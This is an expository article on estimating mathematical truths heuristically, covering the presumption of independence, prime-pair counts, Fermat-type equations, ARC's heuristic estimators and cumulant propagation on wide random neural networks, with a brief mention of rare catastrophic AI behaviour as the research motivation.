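*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers to an unusually large number of mathematical questions of one kind. The questions concern laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, about operations that combine two elements of a set. For every pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, the project's participants determined whether the first implies the second. Of the 22,033,636 possible implications, 37.12% are true. A reasoner that knew only this frequency would give each implication a probability of 37%, and its average squared penalty would be 0.23.

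The project also trained a small neural network on the text of the two laws. The researchers trained it on a random subset of the pairs and tested it on others. At the time, 362 of the hardest implications were still open.

| Share of pairs used for training | Accuracy on the test pairs |
|---|---|
| 60% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 92.2% |

As a check, they replaced the answers with random ones, and accuracy fell to 49.99%.

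These results are less surprising than they look. The researchers divided pairs of laws, rather than the laws themselves, into training and test sets, so the network had already seen nearly every law in the test. Even when it trained on only 0.1% of the pairs, each law was the premise of about five training examples on average. Also, 1,496 of the laws are equivalent to x = y, which is true only in a set with at most one element. Each of these laws implies all 4,694 laws, and together they account for 86% of the true implications. By these counts, a rule that answered "true" exactly when the premise was one of these laws would be right about 95% of the time. Many of them are easy to recognize, because one side is a single variable that doesn't appear on the other.

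The network might also have learned that implication is transitive, meaning that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Bolan and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the smallest training sets contained far fewer pairs than the roughly 600,000 from which the other implications follow. Someone proposed an experiment to test this by shuffling the laws, but nobody had run it. Bolan and colleagues report the network's accuracy but not its calibration, so it is unclear whether the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

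The implications are also very far from an irreducible pattern. If the answers had come from flips of a coin with a 37% chance of heads, storing them would take about 2.6 megabytes. The project's complete table compresses to about 40 kilobytes, while the network takes 700 kilobytes after compression and makes mistakes.

Later work has looked for more informative features of the laws. In *The latent space of equational theories*, Berlioz and Melliès (2026) place each law in a space according to its statistical behaviour on a large sample of finite examples. They find that chains of implications run in surprisingly regular directions. Some regularity is unavoidable, because an example that satisfies a law also satisfies everything the law implies.

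In March 2026, Terence Tao and Damek Davis launched the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a competition based on the same implications. According to a summary on daily.dev, contestants had to write a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes that would help small AI models score above about 50% on 1,200 test problems. Readers can see in a cheat sheet which rules a good guesser uses, information that the network's accuracy does not provide.

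Testing a network on laws left out of its training would better measure how well it generalizes. Bolan and colleagues suggest that the network's guesses could help choose what theorem provers try first on the 57,882 laws with five uses of the operation, but they don't report its accuracy on those laws.

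## Estimating by presuming independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity they can't calculate by treating its parts as unrelated. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) turns this habit into a rule. A reasoner who has estimates of P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related should estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and revise that estimate if an argument later connects the two. If A and B each have probability 1/2, the rule gives an estimate of 1/4, while the laws of probability only require a value between 0 and 1/2.

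Terence Tao had already stated the rule in a 2012 blog post. He also gave a second rule, that people who have noticed a connection should allow for it and treat whatever remains as independent.

The rule can give a probability to a single statement that nobody can check. One example is the statement that some 256-bit input to SHA-256 produces 256 zeros. SHA-256 is a standard function in cryptography that turns any input into 256 bits that show no pattern. If the output bits behave like independent fair coin tosses, each input has a 2^−256 chance of producing all zeros, and there are 2^256 inputs. If different inputs are also independent, the chance that none produces all zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. The rule therefore gives the statement a probability of about 63%.

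### Pairs of primes

The only consecutive numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Presuming independence gives a much larger count. A number near n has a chance of about 1/log n of being prime, so if the primality of n and n + 1 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(log n)². Adding these chances for n from 2 to a billion gives an estimate of about 2.59 million pairs.

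For n and n + 2, the first estimate is again 2.59 million, but here the connection works the other way. If n is odd, so is n + 2. To correct the estimate, we take each small prime p and compare the actual chance that p divides neither number with the chance under independence:

- For p = 2, the actual chance is 1/2, and independence gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This doubles the estimate.
- For p = 3, n must leave a remainder of 2, so the actual chance is 1/3. Independence gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4.
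- For p = 5, the actual chance is 3/5, and independence gives 16/25, so we multiply by 15/16.

Each larger prime p lowers the estimate slightly, multiplying it by p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², and the product of all the factors is about 1.32. The corrected estimate is 3,425,308 pairs below a billion. The actual number is 3,424,506, so the estimate is off by about 0.02%.

The same method predicts that pairs of primes that differ by 6 are twice as common as twin primes. This is because 3 divides both n and n + 6 or neither, which changes the factor for 3 from 3/4 to 3/2. There are about 6.85 million such pairs below a billion, almost exactly twice the number of twin primes. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that estimates of this kind stay accurate however far the count goes, but nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

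### Bad luck and overlooked connections

An estimate like this can be wrong in two ways, and the first is by chance. The corrected estimate for the range from 10,000 to 10,100 is 1.6 pairs of twin primes, but the range contains four. If the pairs occur independently, about 7% of such ranges would contain four or more, so this error is no reason to doubt the method.

The other way is that someone has overlooked a connection, a possibility that the calculated probabilities leave out. The expected number of twin primes grows without limit, so presuming that the pairs are independent gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. Before anyone thought about even numbers, the same argument would have given a probability of 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers consist of two primes.

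Presuming independence can give extreme probabilities, as it does for Goldbach's conjecture. An even number above the range that computers have checked should be the sum of two primes in more than 10^15 ways. If the ways occur independently, the chance that a given number has none is below e^(−10^15), and it shrinks so quickly for larger numbers that the chance of any counterexample is also below e^(−10^15). Nobody should be that confident, because the primes might be connected in some unknown way that makes the presumption of independence wrong. That possibility accounts for almost all of a sensible person's remaining doubt, and the method does not estimate its probability.

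The calculation works for Goldbach's conjecture because larger numbers are less and less likely to fail. If a universal statement instead has infinitely many cases, each with the same small chance of failing, presuming independence gives a probability of 0 that all of them pass.

Presuming independence makes consistency claims look false. There are infinitely many derivations in ZFC, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. Christiano and colleagues think a reasonable method would probably start by presuming that any set of axioms is inconsistent, and revise this only when someone points out why those particular axioms might be consistent. For ZFC, one such reason is the picture of sets being built up in stages. They consider it too early to say whether this reason would be enough, so the method does not support Christiano's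 earlier estimate of 99% that ZFC is consistent.

They also tried to judge how widely the rule applies. From a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since without a formal standard they can't rule out their own bias. The figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

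### Sums of powers

Fermat claimed that a^k + b^k = c^k has no solutions in positive whole numbers when k is above 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, so we can compare the truth with the estimate we would have made by presuming independence.

Suppose b is at most a. Then a^k + b^k lies between a^k and 2a^k, a range that contains a^k numbers. Exactly a of these are sums of the required form, one for each b, and about (2^(1/k) − 1) × a of them are kth powers. If being a sum is unrelated to being a kth power, the expected number of solutions for a given a is about

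(2^(1/k) − 1) / a^(k−2).

For k = 2, this is about 0.41 for every a, so we should expect many solutions, and there are many, the smallest being 3² + 4² = 5². For k = 4, the terms shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite. Christiano and colleagues calculate a probability of 2.8% that any solution exists for k = 4, 0.14% for k = 5 and 0.005% for all larger k combined. Someone who had checked no cases would therefore be about 97% confident that there are no solutions for k above 3.

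They then refine the 2.8% for k = 4 step by step:

| What the argument adds | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so only solutions without a common factor count | 1.4% |
| Sums and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

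All of these steps are reasonable, but the last two move the estimate away from the truth, much as the pupil's tests did for 221. Checking a modest number of additional cases lowers the probability of a solution to about 0.01%.

The method fails for k = 3, where many small chances add up to certainty that the equation has a solution, although it has none. The expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a, which gives about three solutions with a up to a million and infinitely many in total. There are none up to a million, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the estimate were right.

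The mistake was to treat solutions of different sizes as independent. For k = 3, a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there can't be any large ones. Finding this connection is difficult, but it takes far less work than proving Fermat's claim for every k. The connection changes the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

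A similar equation had the opposite outcome. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The expected number of solutions again grows without limit but very slowly, so the method predicts that Euler was wrong and that solutions are rare. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and the smallest one is

95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4.

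A simple count of chances doesn't distinguish these two equations. Before 1988, a mathematician would have had to consider how hard people had looked for a hidden connection in Euler's equation, which is evidence from the history of research rather than from the properties of fourth powers.

### Structure instead of samples

Presuming independence estimates a quantity from how it is put together and needs no sample of cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, contrasts this with sampling by estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, the same property that appears in Pólya's conjecture. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers in this range at random and finds that 600 have the property. Sampling then gives an estimate of 60% for the whole range. A structural estimate starts with a 50%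 chance for every number, replaces that guess with the truth for the 1,000 checked numbers, and leaves the other billion at 50%, which gives about 50.00001%.

If a random sample gave 60%, betting on the structural estimate would be foolish. Christiano and colleagues accept that such evidence eventually outweighs a structural argument. But they expect that someone could then find a reason for the excess, and that including this reason would change a good structural estimate.

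In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Below 100, the counts are 13 and 11. Mathematicians found only decades later that the two remainders are evenly split when primes and their powers are counted together. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves have to leave a remainder of 3 more often.

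This method also differs from learning by track record. Christiano and colleagues point out that logical induction, in which programs bet on theorems, would come to rely on arguments about twin primes after similar ones had succeeded, but would not automatically respond to such an argument the first time it appeared. The two approaches could complement each other, because a reasoner could use a record of past estimates to learn how often an overlooked connection has overturned them.

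### Heuristic estimators

A program can check a formal proof, and Christiano and colleagues ask whether a program could do something similar for arguments that presume independence. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best estimate. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even without arguments. People or other programs have to find the arguments. To get the probability that a statement is true, one uses the estimator on a quantity that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

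They propose that a good estimator should meet these conditions, whatever arguments it has received:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
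- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The conditions about irrelevance and independence are informal, since nobody has defined exactly when an argument relates two quantities.

An estimator can easily break the conditions. Consider a simple one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint between the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB is also 0 or 1, so this estimator returns 1/2, where presuming independence would give 1/4. It also returns 1/2 for each of the products A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, although the products always add up to 1.

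### An estimator that tracks correlations

A better candidate starts from the covariance of X and Y, which is the average of XY minus the product of their averages. It is the correction needed when the average of XY is estimated by presuming that X and Y are independent. For example, suppose U and V are independent random inputs, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, and we want to estimate the average of (U + V)(1 + V). The factors have averages 0 and 1, so presuming that they are independent gives 0. But both factors contain V, so their covariance is 1, and adding it gives the correct average of 1.

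For three quantities, the average of XYZ depends on the three averages, the three covariances and a remainder that reflects only how all three vary together. Averages, covariances and such remainders are the cumulants of first, second and third order, and there are cumulants of every higher order. Christiano and colleagues describe an algorithm, cumulant propagation, that works through a calculation one addition or multiplication at a time, computing the cumulants of each result from those of its inputs. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the algorithm sets all the others to 0.

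This satisfies all the proposed conditions except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z have average 0 and variance 1, and that the algorithm tracks a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z but does not track the one between X and Z. Its estimate of the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative.

The estimate goes wrong because it sets the missing covariance to 0, although two quantities that both follow Y closely must also be correlated with each other. Maximum entropy would fill in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For missing cumulants of higher order, though, a maximum-entropy distribution may not exist, or there may be no known way to approximate it in reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues reject the alternative of replacing every negative estimate of a square with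 0, because it discards the information behind the estimate, and a simple version would also break the rule for sums.

### Choosing which arguments to show

An estimator also has to cope with people who choose arguments to mislead it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, the estimate is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the correct sum, 78.

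Nine of the digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. Someone who presents only those nine proofs moves the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, much further from the truth than 90. Every proof is correct, but an estimator that uses only what the proofs establish can't correct for how someone selected them. Here the other eleven proofs would correct the estimate. With infinitely many cases, someone could keep selecting misleading proofs forever, and Christiano and colleagues describe examples in which estimates never settle in finite time.

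Clever wording can distort an estimate as much as selection can. One way to make arguments about primes precise is to replace the primes with a random set that includes each number n with probability 1/log n. People could then correct this model by proving a property of the primes and considering only random sets with that property. Christiano and colleagues note that this correction lets someone reach any conclusion.

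Suppose, for example, that someone wants to argue that no two primes between 10,000,000 and 10,001,000 differ by 2. The uncorrected random model gives this a chance of about 2%. They consider the property that a set either matches the primes exactly up to a million or has no two members in that interval that differ by 2. The primes trivially have this property, because they match themselves. But a random set almost never matches the primes up to a million, so nearly every random set with the property has no such pair. Conditioning the model on the true fact that the primes have this property therefore raises the estimate from about 2% to nearly 100%.

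The main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts good arguments and resists such tricks. Any convincing informal argument, such as the one about twin primes, should have a formal version that keeps the estimate close to the right value whatever other arguments anyone adds. A programmer could build the answers to known examples into the estimator, so a fair test needs examples the programmer has not seen. Christiano and colleagues believe that every fully precise estimator so far would also accept spurious arguments.

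### Errors that an estimator could have predicted

The 2024 paper also proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If someone can tell in advance that a new argument will raise their estimate, they should raise it now.

One form of the requirement concerns the estimator's estimates of its own outputs. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. Then iterated estimation requires that

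G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square root example, the estimator outputs 90.5 after receiving the proof about √101. This output is itself a mathematical quantity, and before receiving the proof, the estimator should estimate it as 90. A stronger requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator should estimate as 0 the product of the error in its estimate of Y and its estimate of any other quantity X from some of the same arguments. Otherwise one could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X.

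Christiano and colleagues report two difficulties with this form. A programmer could make G satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, without improving its other estimates. G is also likely to be a complicated algorithm, so it is hard to work out how it should estimate its own output.

The other form uses actual errors, averaged over a known distribution of quantities. Suppose an estimator gives every number n near a billion a 1/log n chance, or 4.8%, of being prime. Its estimates are right on average over all these numbers, but on average they are too high for even numbers and too low for odd ones, so the direction of the average error can be predicted from the last digit. For an estimator to be accurate with respect to a predictor, such as whether a number is odd, the product of its error and the predictor must average 0.

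This is easier to check but can be very hard to achieve. For the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables, Christiano and colleagues prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any 3-SAT problem. They conjecture that no accurate estimator for this problem can be computed efficiently. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but they leave the general case open.

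### Tests against sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a benchmark for how close the estimates are to the truth, which none of these conditions measures. The center's *Competing with sampling* explains that, given the same computing time, a structural estimator should have a squared error no larger than that of random sampling. The researchers conjecture that this is possible when estimating the average output of any program, provided the estimator receives a suitable short explanation of the program's structure.

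Structural estimates improve on sampling the most when the event is rare. Suppose an event requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10^18 trials to observe the event once, but about 3 million trials are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. The researchers eventually want to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic that might never appear in a test.

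Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested a refined version of cumulant propagation on simple neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Such a network combines a list of n numbers using an n × n grid of weights, replaces negative results with 0, and repeats the process for several layers. They drew the weights at random, and the algorithm had to estimate each network's average output over random inputs. Sampling estimates this average by running many inputs through the network. The algorithm runs none, and instead computes approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the previous layer, up to some maximum order K.

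In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically small, but a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, is not. Wu and colleagues therefore use a more precise calculation for cumulants that include the same neuron more than once, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order. With these changes, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows, whereas without them it does not improve with width.

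They prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling needs n²/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and requires ε to be small enough. It also assumes each neuron applies a polynomial, so it doesn't strictly cover the networks in the main experiments.

The networks in those experiments were up to 256 units wide, and the reference values came from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, measured by arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Choosing sample inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

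Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of a rare event, in which an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, sampling that many times is worse than answering 0. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000.

These comparisons count operations, not running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware.

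A more basic limitation is that the weights were random, which usually makes the cumulants that the algorithm ignores small. Training selects weights for the behaviour they produce, and can make particular high-order cumulants important, so ignoring them may make the estimates inaccurate. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

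The researchers hope to handle trained networks by recording structure as training creates it and passing this record to the estimator as an argument. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks. According to the center's overview, its researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying and using structure. The overview's author would regard continued failure on simple models as "a huge red flag".
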